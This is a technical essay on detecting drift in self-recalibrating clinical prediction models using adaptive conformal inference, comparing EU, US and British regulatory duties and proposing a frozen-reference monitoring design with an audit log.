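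A valid monitor can still be slow to detect drift. In one set of simulations, Feng and colleagues had clinicians treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. This over-trust substantially delayed the alarm when drift mainly affected high-risk patients, because hardly any of them remained untreated, but it made little difference when drift was symmetric between low and high risks. In another set, selection bias changed at the same moment as the risk, violating the assumption that it stays constant, and the monitor's chance of detecting the change in risk fell by 30%. Where drift among treated patients is likely, Feng and colleagues suggest gathering more informative data, for example by withholding the model's recommendation for randomly chosen patients when that is ethical.

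### The postoperative nausea calculator

Feng and colleagues tested their monitor on a model for nausea and vomiting after surgery, which helps clinicians decide who should get preventive drugs. They simulated its use with past records of 2,434 UCSF patients. The model was a random forest trained on operations between January 2018 and May 2019, with sex, smoking, age, blood tests and a standard grade of physical health as inputs. The monitor excluded patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs, which counted as extra treatment.

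The monitor is a CUSUM chart for calibration. For patient $i$, let $Y_i$ be 1 if nausea occurred and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ the risk expected from past calibration, and $Z_i$ a list of inputs to the monitor, such as a constant and the model's prediction. The chart shows

$$C_t=\max_{s\le t}\Big\|\sum_{i=s}^{t}(Y_i-p_i)\,Z_i\Big\|,$$

where the double bars add up the absolute values of the components. With only the constant, a patient with an expected risk of 30% adds 0.7 to the sum if nausea occurs and subtracts 0.3 if it does not. If calibration still holds, the sum wanders around zero. If the true risk has risen to 40%, it grows by 0.1 per patient on average. The maximum over starting points $s$ serves the same purpose as DriftOCP's scan.

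The procedure updates the alarm limit as patients arrive. It simulates many sets of outcomes for those patients, assuming calibration has not changed, and sets the limit so that a chosen share of the resulting charts crosses it. This handles a changing mix of patients, but the procedure has to estimate the original calibration from an initial sample. When that sample was small, the false alarm rate in simulations was higher than intended.

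For the locked random forest, this initial sample was 200 patients, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and crossed its limit late that year. Feng and colleagues list three possible reasons: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' general health. They recommend that a quality team look for the cause of such an alarm.

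They then retrained the random forest every ten patients, using 40% of the stream for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Its AUC fell to 0.59 early in the pandemic and recovered to 0.63, and the chart detected no change in calibration. Retraining improved the ranking somewhat, which recalibration alone had not done. Clinicians would have had usable probabilities again without waiting for an investigation, but at an AUC of 0.63 the model still ranked the wrong patient higher in 37% of pairs.

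But the locked model's alarm also pointed to a change in the hospital's practice. If the new way of giving anti-nausea drugs had raised the risk for some patients, a retrained model would have learned to predict the higher risk accurately. Its calibration chart would not have raised an alarm, and nobody would have had a reason to review the change. Feng and colleagues have both results only because they also ran the locked model.

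In their simulations, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. After a smaller change, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs, because the model often recovered its calibration before enough evidence had accumulated. Feng and colleagues describe this as a competition between monitoring and updating, and see it as an opportunity to extend a model's useful life. But faster updates, like larger step sizes in ACI, leave the monitor with less evidence.

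The nausea study is weaker evidence on this point than the simulations. Its alarm limits allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the locked model's alarm is only suggestive. The study also assumes conditional exchangeability, but the department's change in drug use could have altered which patients received fewer than two drugs. In that case, the chart could have moved even if the risk in the whole population had not changed.

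The two charts also cover different periods. The retrained version set aside part of the stream, so collecting its 200 initial patients took from July 2019 until monitoring began in October 2020. That baseline includes the months after May 2020, when the locked model's chart was already climbing. The second chart could therefore show only whether calibration changed again after October. It might have been just as quiet if the retrained model had fallen out of calibration in May and recovered by autumn.

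## Legal duties when a deployed system recalibrates automatically

The law governs whether a company that sells a self-recalibrating model as a medical device may repair it without reporting that it has become worse. Regulators assess a device in a particular state, but ACI changes that state after every outcome. The rules therefore have to specify whether the device may recalibrate without a new approval, and what the company must monitor and report.

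The rules are easier to compare with an example. Every five minutes, a hypothetical device forecasts a diabetic patient's blood glucose half an hour ahead, with a 90% prediction interval that ACI resizes. When the device went on sale, the average interval was the forecast plus or minus 20 mg/dL. A year later it is plus or minus 26, which is 30% wider, and the intervals still contain 90% of the readings. The device warns the patient whenever the interval extends below 70 mg/dL, a common threshold for low glucose. At the average width, it used to warn at forecasts below 90 and now does so below 96.

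### The AI Act and planned changes

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess it, and the glucose device would probably need such an assessment.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the current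 text).

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording seems to cover ACI, even though ACI does not change the model itself.

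It is less clear what counts as determining a change in advance. On the day of the assessment, the provider knows the update rule, the step size and the target level, but not the future levels or interval widths, which depend on data that have not arrived. Article 43(4) mentions changes to both the system and its performance, and a provider who files only the rule has arguably determined only the first. Filing a range for performance as well would be safer. If the documentation allowed average half-widths from 16 to 24 mg/dL, for example, the current 26 would be outside the plan. Even then, the modification would be substantial only if it also affected compliance or the intended purpose.

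The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. These were still in development in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank with company support.

### Monitoring, logs and incidents under the AI Act

Article 72 requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system based on a written plan. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, the monitoring system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the Act's requirements.

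One of those requirements, Article 15, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, consistent performance over the life cycle, and a statement of the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. A monitoring plan that tracks only coverage would be hard to defend under Article 72, because ACI holds coverage steady even when the forecasts become less accurate. Article 72 doesn't, however, name interval width or any other measure that the plan must track.

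The Act leaves open how much accuracy is appropriate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's rules on robustness and cybersecurity. The Act's definition of performance is also open to argument, because it refers to the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The glucose device's performance is unchanged if its stated purpose is to give intervals that contain 90% of readings, but it has probably fallen if the purpose is to help patients decide when to eat.

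Article 15(4), as reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. The glucose device could easily develop one. Suppose it forecasts 84 mg/dL and warns the patient, who eats, and the reading rises to 130. ACI counts this as a miss and widens the next interval. Wider intervals produce more warnings, more snacks and more misses, so the intervals could keep growing even if the model is as good as before.

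High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of the logs, which include identifying risks and substantial modifications and supporting post-market monitoring. The article does not specify whether each change in the adapted level must be logged. If the documentation limits the level or the width, a provider needs to record both to know whether the device has stayed within those limits.

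Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report only serious incidents. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A prediction interval that becomes 30% wider does not meet this definition. Providers generally have 15 days to report, with shorter deadlines for deaths and some other cases. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits these reports to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, since the medical device rules already cover harm to patients.

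Article 20 may apply sooner. A provider with reason to think that a system no longer complies must correct it immediately and, if the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, inform the authorities. This duty applies even if no one has been injured, but it depends on the provider noticing the decline.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The regulation left the Act's general application date unchanged, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

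| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act applies in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit some duties where product law gives equivalent protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a template for the monitoring plan |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment |
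| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply in August 2026 because they are outside the postponed sections. But those sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so on the most natural reading, providers have no Article 72 duties for a medical device until August 2028.

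The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The European Union's Omnibus removed that power and instead provides for guidance that includes a voluntary template. Its recitals justify the change as giving providers flexibility to design monitoring that suits their own organisation. Providers of stand-alone systems may get the guidance only three months before their duties begin. Until the guidance is published, no official document specifies whether a plan for an adaptive system should track interval width, a frozen reference or anything else.

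Older devices may remain exempt from the Act's high-risk rules for much longer. If the first unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market before August 2028, those rules apply only after a significant change to its design. Automatic recalibration probably isn't such a change, because the update rule stays the same and only its output changes, but the Omnibus doesn't mention this case. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

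The Commission can also limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to regulated products whose own legislation protects people equally well. Those articles include the rules on logs and feedback loops, but not the post-market monitoring duty in Article 72. Providers of medical devices may build that monitoring into the system they already run under medical device law, provided the protection is equivalent.

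### The Medical Device Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, already applies to the glucose device. It has no equivalent of Article 43(4) of the AI Act for systems that keep learning. The manufacturer may need approval from a notified body, an independent assessor, for changes that could affect safety or performance. A manufacturer can present the update rule as part of the original design, so that a change in the level is normal operation, but the Regulation doesn't guarantee that a notified body will agree.

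The EU Medical Device Regulation's surveillance rules are more detailed than the AI Act's. Article 83 requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's lifetime. Article 84 requires a surveillance plan, which under Annex III must contain suitable indicators and threshold values for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk. Articles 85 and 86 require periodic reports, which manufacturers must update at least once a year for devices in the two highest risk classes, IIb and III.

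The Regulation's definition of an incident includes "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device". Manufacturers must report serious incidents under Article 87, normally within 15 days. Article 88 adds trend reporting, which can apply before anyone is seriously harmed. Under it, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and has led, or may lead, to unacceptable risks. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and observation period in its surveillance plan.

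That choice can determine whether the wider glucose intervals appear in a trend report. If half-widths are normally distributed across forecasts with a mean of 20 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 4, widening every interval by 30% raises the mean to 26 and the standard deviation to 5.2.

| What the plan counts as an incident | Before, per 1,000 forecasts | After, per 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
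| A reading outside its interval | 100 | 100 |
| A half-width above 30 mg/dL | 6 | 221 |

A manufacturer that counts only misses finds no trend, even though the number of very wide intervals has increased 36-fold. A manufacturer that does count the wide intervals still has to judge whether the extra warnings and vaguer forecasts create an unacceptable risk, because Article 88 does not require a report of every statistically significant change.

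### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, lets a manufacturer obtain approval for future changes together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission.

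The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, under the title *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The guidance recommends three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
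2. The modification protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation with acceptance criteria set in advance, and the procedure for releasing updates.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The guidance covers both automatic changes and changes that need human action. Manufacturers should state which kind they plan and whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between sites or patients. ACI would make automatic changes in the glucose device, and these would differ between patients if each patient has a separate level.

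The recommended procedure is easiest to follow for occasional updates, where a manufacturer retrains a model, tests it against the acceptance criteria and releases it only if it passes. ACI makes as many as 288 changes a day for one patient, with no test before each takes effect. A manufacturer would therefore have to validate the update rule in advance, for example on simulated streams with several kinds of drift, and set limits on the changes it can make. The guidance doesn't specify how wide those limits may be for such a method. It also isn't binding law, so the authorised plan for the individual device matters more.

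The FDA can require a plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not function as intended under the plan. If the glucose plan caps the average half-width at 24 mg/dL, an increase to 26 puts the device outside its authorisation. If the plan requires only 90% coverage, the device still complies with the wider intervals.

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. A malfunction includes a failure to meet performance specifications, which include every claim in the labelling. If the label gives an average half-width of 20 mg/dL, the wider intervals may therefore be a malfunction, though not necessarily a reportable one. If the label mentions only coverage, they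 probably aren't a malfunction.

The United States has no general duty of continuous performance monitoring comparable to Article 83 of the European regulation. The FDA can order surveillance of particular devices or require it as a condition of approval. In September 2025, it requested public comment on measuring the performance of AI-enabled devices in real-world use. It asked about performance measures, data sources, drift, and what should trigger a closer evaluation. The FDA proposed no new requirements in the request, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

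### The surveillance rules in Great Britain

New surveillance rules for medical devices took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to keep a surveillance system and a plan, prepare periodic reports and trend reports, and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, down from 30. Northern Ireland follows the European regulation instead.

These rules provide no way to approve future changes in advance. In 2023, the British regulator (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published guiding principles for predetermined change control plans, but the principles are not law, so manufacturers have to apply the older rules on device changes. Many software products in Great Britain are still in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own devices, so no outside body reviews their recalibration.

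### The wider interval under each regime

The table applies the rules to the glucose device, assuming that the AI Act's high-risk duties have begun and that nobody has been harmed.

| Regime | Clear from the text | Depends on the manufacturer's documents | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The provider must monitor performance and keep logs; wider intervals alone are not a serious incident | Whether the widening is a planned change; which accuracy metrics the instructions declare | Whether filing the update rule is enough; how much accuracy loss breaks Article 15 |
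| Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer must track performance and reassess benefit and risk | Indicators, thresholds and the statistical test for trends | Whether wider intervals with correct coverage are a deterioration in performance |
| United States | Changes within an authorised plan need no new submission | Limits on width, notification duties and claims in the labelling | How the FDA would judge a method that changes after every outcome |
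| Great Britain | The manufacturer must run surveillance and report serious incidents and qualifying trends | Indicators and thresholds in the surveillance plan | How the rules on device changes apply to continuous recalibration |

None of these regimes automatically requires a report to the authorities when intervals widen by 30%, but none accepts steady coverage as proof that the device is fine. The European and British rules require the manufacturer to look at performance more broadly, and a manufacturer who records interval width has to explain the increase. A manufacturer who documents only coverage is in a weaker legal position than one with a width limit, but is also less likely to notice an increase that needs explaining.

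### Approval burdens and bio-creep

Regulators could not review every recalibration of a device like this, and slower reviews can leave patients with an outdated model. In *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* (2021), Gilbert and colleagues, several of whom worked for the symptom-checker company Ada Health, argue that rules written when devices changed slowly create major problems for models that learn in near real time. They support change protocols that regulators agree to in advance and ask the EU to explain how these would work. In the recitals of the EU's Omnibus, European lawmakers have since made a related complaint about their own rules, that late technical standards and late national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected.

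Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argue in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* that regulators should prioritize continuous risk monitoring, because a locked algorithm can also become unsafe when the data change. The drift of unchanged hospital models supports their point about locked algorithms.

*RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a safety programme for AI in radiology. Its contributors come from universities, hospitals and companies, including NVIDIA and deepc, which sells a platform for running such products. Under the proposal, hospitals would measure drift and recalibrate models, manufacturers would be alerted when checks on a model's outputs fail, and clinicians would review highly uncertain results. The contributors consider it too expensive to monitor each of the nearly 700 AI products then on the market separately, so they recommend a shared platform.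 That would suit deepc commercially, but the cost problem is real for any hospital that uses dozens of models.

The opposing worry is that a series of acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) study this in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. They borrow the term bio-creep from drug trials, where a new drug can be slightly worse than the existing one and still count as non-inferior. If each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, the losses accumulate.

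For the glucose device, suppose a plan accepts any update that widens the average interval by no more than 5% from the previous version. Six updates could each pass and together widen the average interval by 34%. The test can also pass an unacceptable update by chance. If it does so 5% of the time, the probability of at least one wrong approval in 20 independent tests of such updates is 64%.

Feng and colleagues treat approval as a sequence of hypothesis tests. In their simulations, simple policies that didn't control the overall error rate regularly led to bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates. They then designed two policies that limit harmful approvals over the whole sequence through alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of a fixed error allowance and each successful test restores some of it. These policies controlled bio-creep and still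 approved most of the useful updates. But their guarantees assume a constant population and data source, and that assumption fails in the settings where a device needs ACI.

ACI can produce the same gradual decline without any approvals, so a limit on interval width must also be set relative to the width at first approval. American law already uses a fixed baseline in one place. When another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to an existing device, it must compare the product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one that has changed under a plan. This prevents a decline from passing to the next product, but it doesn't limit how far the first device may decline under its own plan.

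## Designs that repair and report together

An operator can keep coverage on target for users and still alert the people responsible for the model. How to combine the two depends on which matters more when they conflict, and quality engineers disagreed about that long before ACI existed.

### The case for repairing first

Users need protection while someone investigates. The glucose device from the previous section makes 288 forecasts a day. If its errors grow by 30% and a review takes three weeks, intervals of the old width miss about 640 more readings than their nominal coverage allows. With ACI, the excess is about 14.

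Some drift cannot be removed at its source. Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992), in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, point out that a plant often cannot eliminate variation in a raw material such as crude oil, so it has to compensate. Other drift is mild enough to correct without an alarm, as *WATCH* does with small input shifts.

Alarms also take up staff time. At 288 outcomes a day, one false alarm per 26,000 outcomes is about one every three months for each device. A company that monitored 1,000 devices separately would get about 11 false alarms a day, even if the errors were independent, and staff who rarely find a real problem may stop investigating alarms.

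Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, also prioritize coverage. They compare prediction set sizes only among methods that meet the coverage requirement, because a narrow set is useless if it regularly misses the true value.

### The case for reporting first

Montgomery and Jennings say in *Statistical Methods in Process Monitoring and Control* that the most important use of a control chart is to improve the process. That means finding the root cause of a disturbance, and they warn that a cosmetic solution brings no lasting improvement. Vander Wiel and colleagues quote the process-control researcher MacGregor, who wrote in 1988 that automatic adjustments could be seen as "bandaids that hide things that should be improved at the process level".

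Automatic repair weakens the incentive to find out what went wrong. A manager who sees 90% coverage and hears no complaints has little reason to pay for an investigation, so a broken sensor can stay in place for years. Tsung (2001) warns in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes* that masked faults may eventually lead to catastrophic failures.

Intervals can also maintain their coverage but stop being useful. If the glucose device's errors doubled, its average interval would be the forecast plus or minus 40 mg/dL, and it would warn of low glucose at every forecast below 110. The intervals would still contain 90% of readings, but many ordinary readings are below 110, so patients would learn to ignore the warnings.

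Supporters of repair can reply that an alarm provides neither protection nor improvement unless someone acts on it. Montgomery and Jennings agree that a chart only detects problems, and they say a plan for responding to its signals is vital.

The two positions conflict only if the repair destroys the evidence of drift. ACI removes most of that evidence from the coverage record, but an operator can preserve it elsewhere.

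### The precedent in industrial quality control

Statistical process control uses charts to find and remove the causes of variation, while automatic process control adjusts the process continuously to keep the product on target. The quality expert W. Edwards Deming argued that adjusting a stable process makes its output worse. *Exponentially weighted moving average and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* confirms this for independent observations but notes that adjustment can help when a process drifts, as many industrial processes do. ACI has the same weakness on stable data, where its fluctuating level makes the intervals slightly longer.

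Box and Kramer's (1992) *Statistical Process Monitoring and Feedback Adjustment* examines the reasons for both practices and the assumptions behind them, which engineers often leave unstated. Its examples show that the best control scheme depends on the kind of disturbance, the process dynamics and the costs involved.

Vander Wiel and colleagues combined adjustment and monitoring at a General Electric plant that made a polymer resin in five reactors. The target viscosity was 100 in coded units, and operators could correct it by changing the amount of catalyst in the next batch. Let $y_t$ be the deviation of a batch's viscosity from 100 and $u_t$ the deviation of the next batch's catalyst from the usual 50 gallons. The new rule was

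$$u_t = 0.8\,u_{t-1} - 0.4\,y_t .$$

For 106 batches from 1988, the calculated typical deviation was 6.0 without adjustment and 3.0 under the rule. Skilled operators had achieved 4.2.

The rule only partly corrects a permanent change. If the underlying viscosity jumps, about 26% of the jump remains in the product. An integral term, which responds to the running total of past deviations, would have removed the rest. Vander Wiel and colleagues left it out at first because they wanted to detect such jumps and eliminate their causes. They monitored the remaining deviation with a CUSUM chart designed to quickly detect an average deviation of 2.8, which under this partial correction corresponds to an underlying jump of 10.9.

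Engineers traced the chart's alarms to a faulty catalyst valve and to reactions that the plant could not cool or heat fast enough. The plant reprogrammed its temperature control and began a major upgrade of its heat exchangers. The standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35%, and almost no product failed its specifications afterward. These gains combine the effects of the rule, the chart and other engineering work at the time, so they do not measure the effect of monitoring alone.

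The engineers also had to decide how many charts to run. Most changes affected a whole group of reactors, so they used one chart per group. Grouping the glucose devices, for example by sensor model, would also reduce false alarms. But grouping dilutes a fault in one unit, and opposite shifts in two units can cancel out.

If the controller does include an integral term, a permanent shift disappears from the average product completely. Tsung describes the short period before the correction takes full effect as a "window of opportunity", after which a chart of the product has little left to detect. The variation moves into the controller's corrections. For a common model of disturbances and the adjustment rule that minimises squared error,

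$$\sigma^2_{\text{correction}} = \sigma^2_{\text{disturbance}} - \sigma^2_{\text{product}} .$$

Tsung simulated a shift of two standard deviations and compared a chart of the product with a chart of the corrections, setting both to give a false alarm about once every 370 observations. With one persistent disturbance, the chart of the corrections detected the shift after 7.6 observations on average and the chart of the product after 40.9. With a disturbance that tended to alternate in sign, the chart of the corrections took 56.2 observations on average and the chart of the product took 2.9. Engineers seldom know the disturbance well enough to choose between the charts, so Tsung recommends monitoring the product and the corrections together.

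### ACI as an integral controller

By the telescoping identity, ACI's level equals its starting value minus the step size times the running total of coverage errors, which makes ACI an integral controller, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. The miss rate corresponds to the product, the target level to the desired viscosity and the adapted level to the catalyst. If the calibration scores are fixed, a permanent increase in the model's prediction errors therefore disappears from the miss rate but continues to affect the level.

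The analogy fails because extra catalyst restores the resin's proper viscosity at negligible cost, whereas ACI's correction leaves the forecast as poor as before and gives the user a larger set. The size of ACI's correction is therefore a measure of lost quality that can be used for monitoring.

A plant's controls also have physical limits, since a fully open valve can't open any further, but ACI can always issue the set of all possible answers.

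Monitoring both the misses and the level gives no more information than monitoring either one, because anyone who knows the update rule can calculate one from the other. Vander Wiel and colleagues make the same point about viscosity and catalyst under their rule. An operator who wants additional evidence has to record something else, such as the size of the errors.

Finally, it is easier with ACI than in the plant to find out what would have happened without the correction. In the plant, this requires an estimate of how strongly catalyst affects viscosity. A batch that reaches a viscosity of 100 with four extra gallons of catalyst would have reached 94 without them if each gallon adds 1.5 units, but 95.6 if each adds 1.1. Vander Wiel and colleagues obtained both estimates from different data. With ACI, the operator can check whether the outcome falls inside the uncorrected interval, as long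 as the intervals do not influence the outcomes.

### Two channels on the same cases

This makes it possible to repair coverage fully and still keep the evidence of drift, which the polymer plant could do only by leaving part of each jump uncorrected. One channel serves users and the other runs the frozen reference:

1. When the operator approves the model, they save a copy of it with its calibration scores and threshold. They also record its coverage, accuracy and average set size on held-out cases. The copy never changes.
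2. For each new case, the live system and the frozen copy both produce a prediction set before the outcome arrives. Users see only the adapted set.
3. After the outcome arrives, ACI updates its level. The frozen copy's error goes to a separate alarm, such as a CUSUM chart or a test martingale. The alarm does not affect ACI, and ACI does not affect the alarm.
4. If the alarm goes off, ACI keeps running. A named person receives the log and has a fixed time to decide whether to accept the change, repair the data feed, retrain the model or withdraw it.
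5. After retraining, the operator adds a frozen copy of the new version and keeps the original.

Unlike a self-updating model, the frozen copy does not learn from outcomes, so both channels can use every outcome. But if the adapted sets change the outcomes, as they do with the glucose device, that feedback affects both channels.

Feng and colleagues note that calibration can fail because the data have changed or because the updating procedure has not kept up, and that either is a reason for an alarm. Comparing the two channels helps to distinguish the causes.

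| Frozen reference | Recent coverage of adapted sets | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | on target | drift that the repair has absorbed |
| alarm | too low | drift that the repair has not caught up with or cannot correct |
| quiet | too low | a fault in the repair, such as lost outcomes or a bad retraining |

The design roughly doubles the computation, and the frozen model needs its original inputs. If a hospital replaces a laboratory test, the frozen model may stop working or raise an alarm because of the new format. After the operator accepts a permanent change, the original alarm stays on, so a second reference is needed to detect further changes.

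### A minimal log

The log needs enough entries to cover the blind spots of the adapted level:

- the adapted level, with the number of outcomes received and the date of the latest one;
- the threshold, which reveals drift that a moving calibration window has absorbed;
- the size of the adapted set relative to the frozen set on the same cases, so that differences between easy and hard cases largely cancel;
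- the coverage of the frozen sets;
- accuracy, including the average signed error, because a better-centred interval can hide a bias in the forecasts;
- every reset, scheduled recalibration and retraining;
- the share of infinite sets or sets containing every label.

The excerpt below uses the running example, with fixed calibration scores and a step size of 0.005. The errors grow by 30% just after outcome 1,000. The entries are expected values, so those in a real log would fluctuate around them. The first three rows give the current state, and the coverage, error and infinite-set rows describe the latest 250 outcomes.

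| Entry | Outcome 1,000 | Outcome 1,250 | Outcome 1,500 | Outcome 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted level | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Threshold | 1.65 | 2.05 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| Set size relative to frozen set | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| Coverage of adapted sets | 90% | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| Coverage of frozen sets | 90% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
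| Average signed error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infinite sets | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Events | none | frozen alarm at about 1,120 | none | none |

Someone who receives only the adapted sets' coverage sees one poor period and then a return to normal. At outcome 2,000, the frozen coverage, the error and the relative set size still show the decline. With a moving window of 500 scores, the level would be back near 0.10 by then, but the other signs would remain. The operator cannot identify the cause from the log, and so should also keep the errors of a simple benchmark forecast.

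An auditor can check the log with one calculation. By outcome 2,000, the adapted sets have had about 13.5 more misses than the target allows. Multiplying that excess by the step size, 0.005, gives 0.0675, which matches the fall in the level from 0.100 to 0.0325. If the two figures in a real log do not match, outcomes are missing or someone has changed the update.

### Limits on automatic repair

An operator may want to stop the repair before the sets become useless. A floor on the adapted level does this only while the calibration scores are fixed. With a moving calibration window, larger new scores widen the sets even if the level stays the same, so the operator needs a cap on set size in the original units.

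Suppose the cap is 1.5 times the original half-width, or 2.47 in the running example. The last column of the table assumes that the system sends some cases to a person instead of issuing an interval.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Miss rate of the widest allowed interval | Smallest share of cases to hand over for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 6% | none |
| 1.5 | 10% | none |
| 2.0 | 22% | 54% |
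| 3.0 | 41% | 76% |

Without hand-over, the cap removes the coverage guarantee. When the errors double, the widest allowed interval misses 22% of outcomes, so no adapted level can bring the miss rate down to 10%. The proof fails because a level below zero no longer ensures a hit, so the level can keep falling and the number of excess misses has no upper limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues' theorem for conformal PID control similarly requires a correction that can reach the largest possible score, and a cap below that score violates this condition.

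A cap on interval width also causes what control engineers call integral windup, in which the level keeps falling after the intervals can no longer widen. With doubled errors, the level falls by about 0.0006 per outcome while the cap applies, and after 1,000 such outcomes it is near −0.57. If the errors then return to normal, the intervals stay at their maximum width for about another 1,360 outcomes while the level climbs back. Setting a floor on the level prevents this, but the level's fall then no longer measures the excess misses, so the log needs a separate count of them.

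Handing over a case formally preserves the guarantee if the operator counts it as a set containing every answer. But this protects users poorly if the system hands over a case only when ACI's level drops below zero. The choice then depends on recent hits and misses rather than on which cases are difficult, and the intervals users do receive still miss at least 22% of the time. It would be safer to hand over every case once the cap has applied for some fixed period, until someone has reviewed the model. If that is impractical, the system should at least report its recent coverage instead of 90%.

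Hand-over also requires someone to take the cases. If its errors doubled, the glucose device would have to withhold more than 150 forecasts a day. No clinician could review them all, so the device would have to tell the patient that no forecast is available and show the current reading instead. Hand-over was easier in the polymer plant, where operators sometimes overrode an earlier adjustment scheme when the laboratory reported a very extreme viscosity.

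### What has been tried

The polymer plant ran automatic adjustment and a separate alarm in daily production, and the alarms led to physical repairs. This is good evidence that the combination can work, but it comes from one plant, where engineers could inspect valves and reactors. The operator of a prediction model may be unable to control what causes it to drift.

The closest clinical example is the nausea study by Feng and colleagues, which ran a locked model and a retrained one on past patient records. It did not test whether a hospital would act on the locked model's alarm while the retrained model appeared to be working. *WATCH* combines adaptation with alarms, but its published tests also use existing data sets, not a live service.

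Li and Zhu's method could compare the two channels formally. It takes several conformal systems running on the same outcomes and lists those that may still have the smallest sets among the systems with adequate coverage. With a chosen probability, the list includes the best system at every moment, however often someone checks it. The frozen intervals in the running example are narrower than the adapted ones, so they stay on the list until there is enough evidence that they miss too often, and their removal would be a sign of drift with a known date.

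Li and Zhu propose this method for choosing between methods, and it would be slow as an alarm. It cannot reliably certify a system as adequate if the miss rate is exactly on target, so the operator has to allow some tolerance. It also averages coverage since the start, so good outcomes before a change delay the alarm. With a tolerance of two percentage points and 1,000 good outcomes before the change, the frozen intervals' average miss rate does not exceed 12% until about 230 outcomes after it. The method takes even longer to exclude those intervals, because the evidence has to rule out chance.

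No published deployment appears to combine ACI with a frozen reference, a log like this one and limits on the repair. The statistical parts are well understood separately, but nobody has established where to set a cap or how users respond when a system withholds its forecasts. Those who would report first worry mainly that people stop looking for causes once coverage is back to normal, and this is also untested. A trial could give some sites the full log and alarm and others only the coverage figure, then measure how long each group takes to find the same fault.
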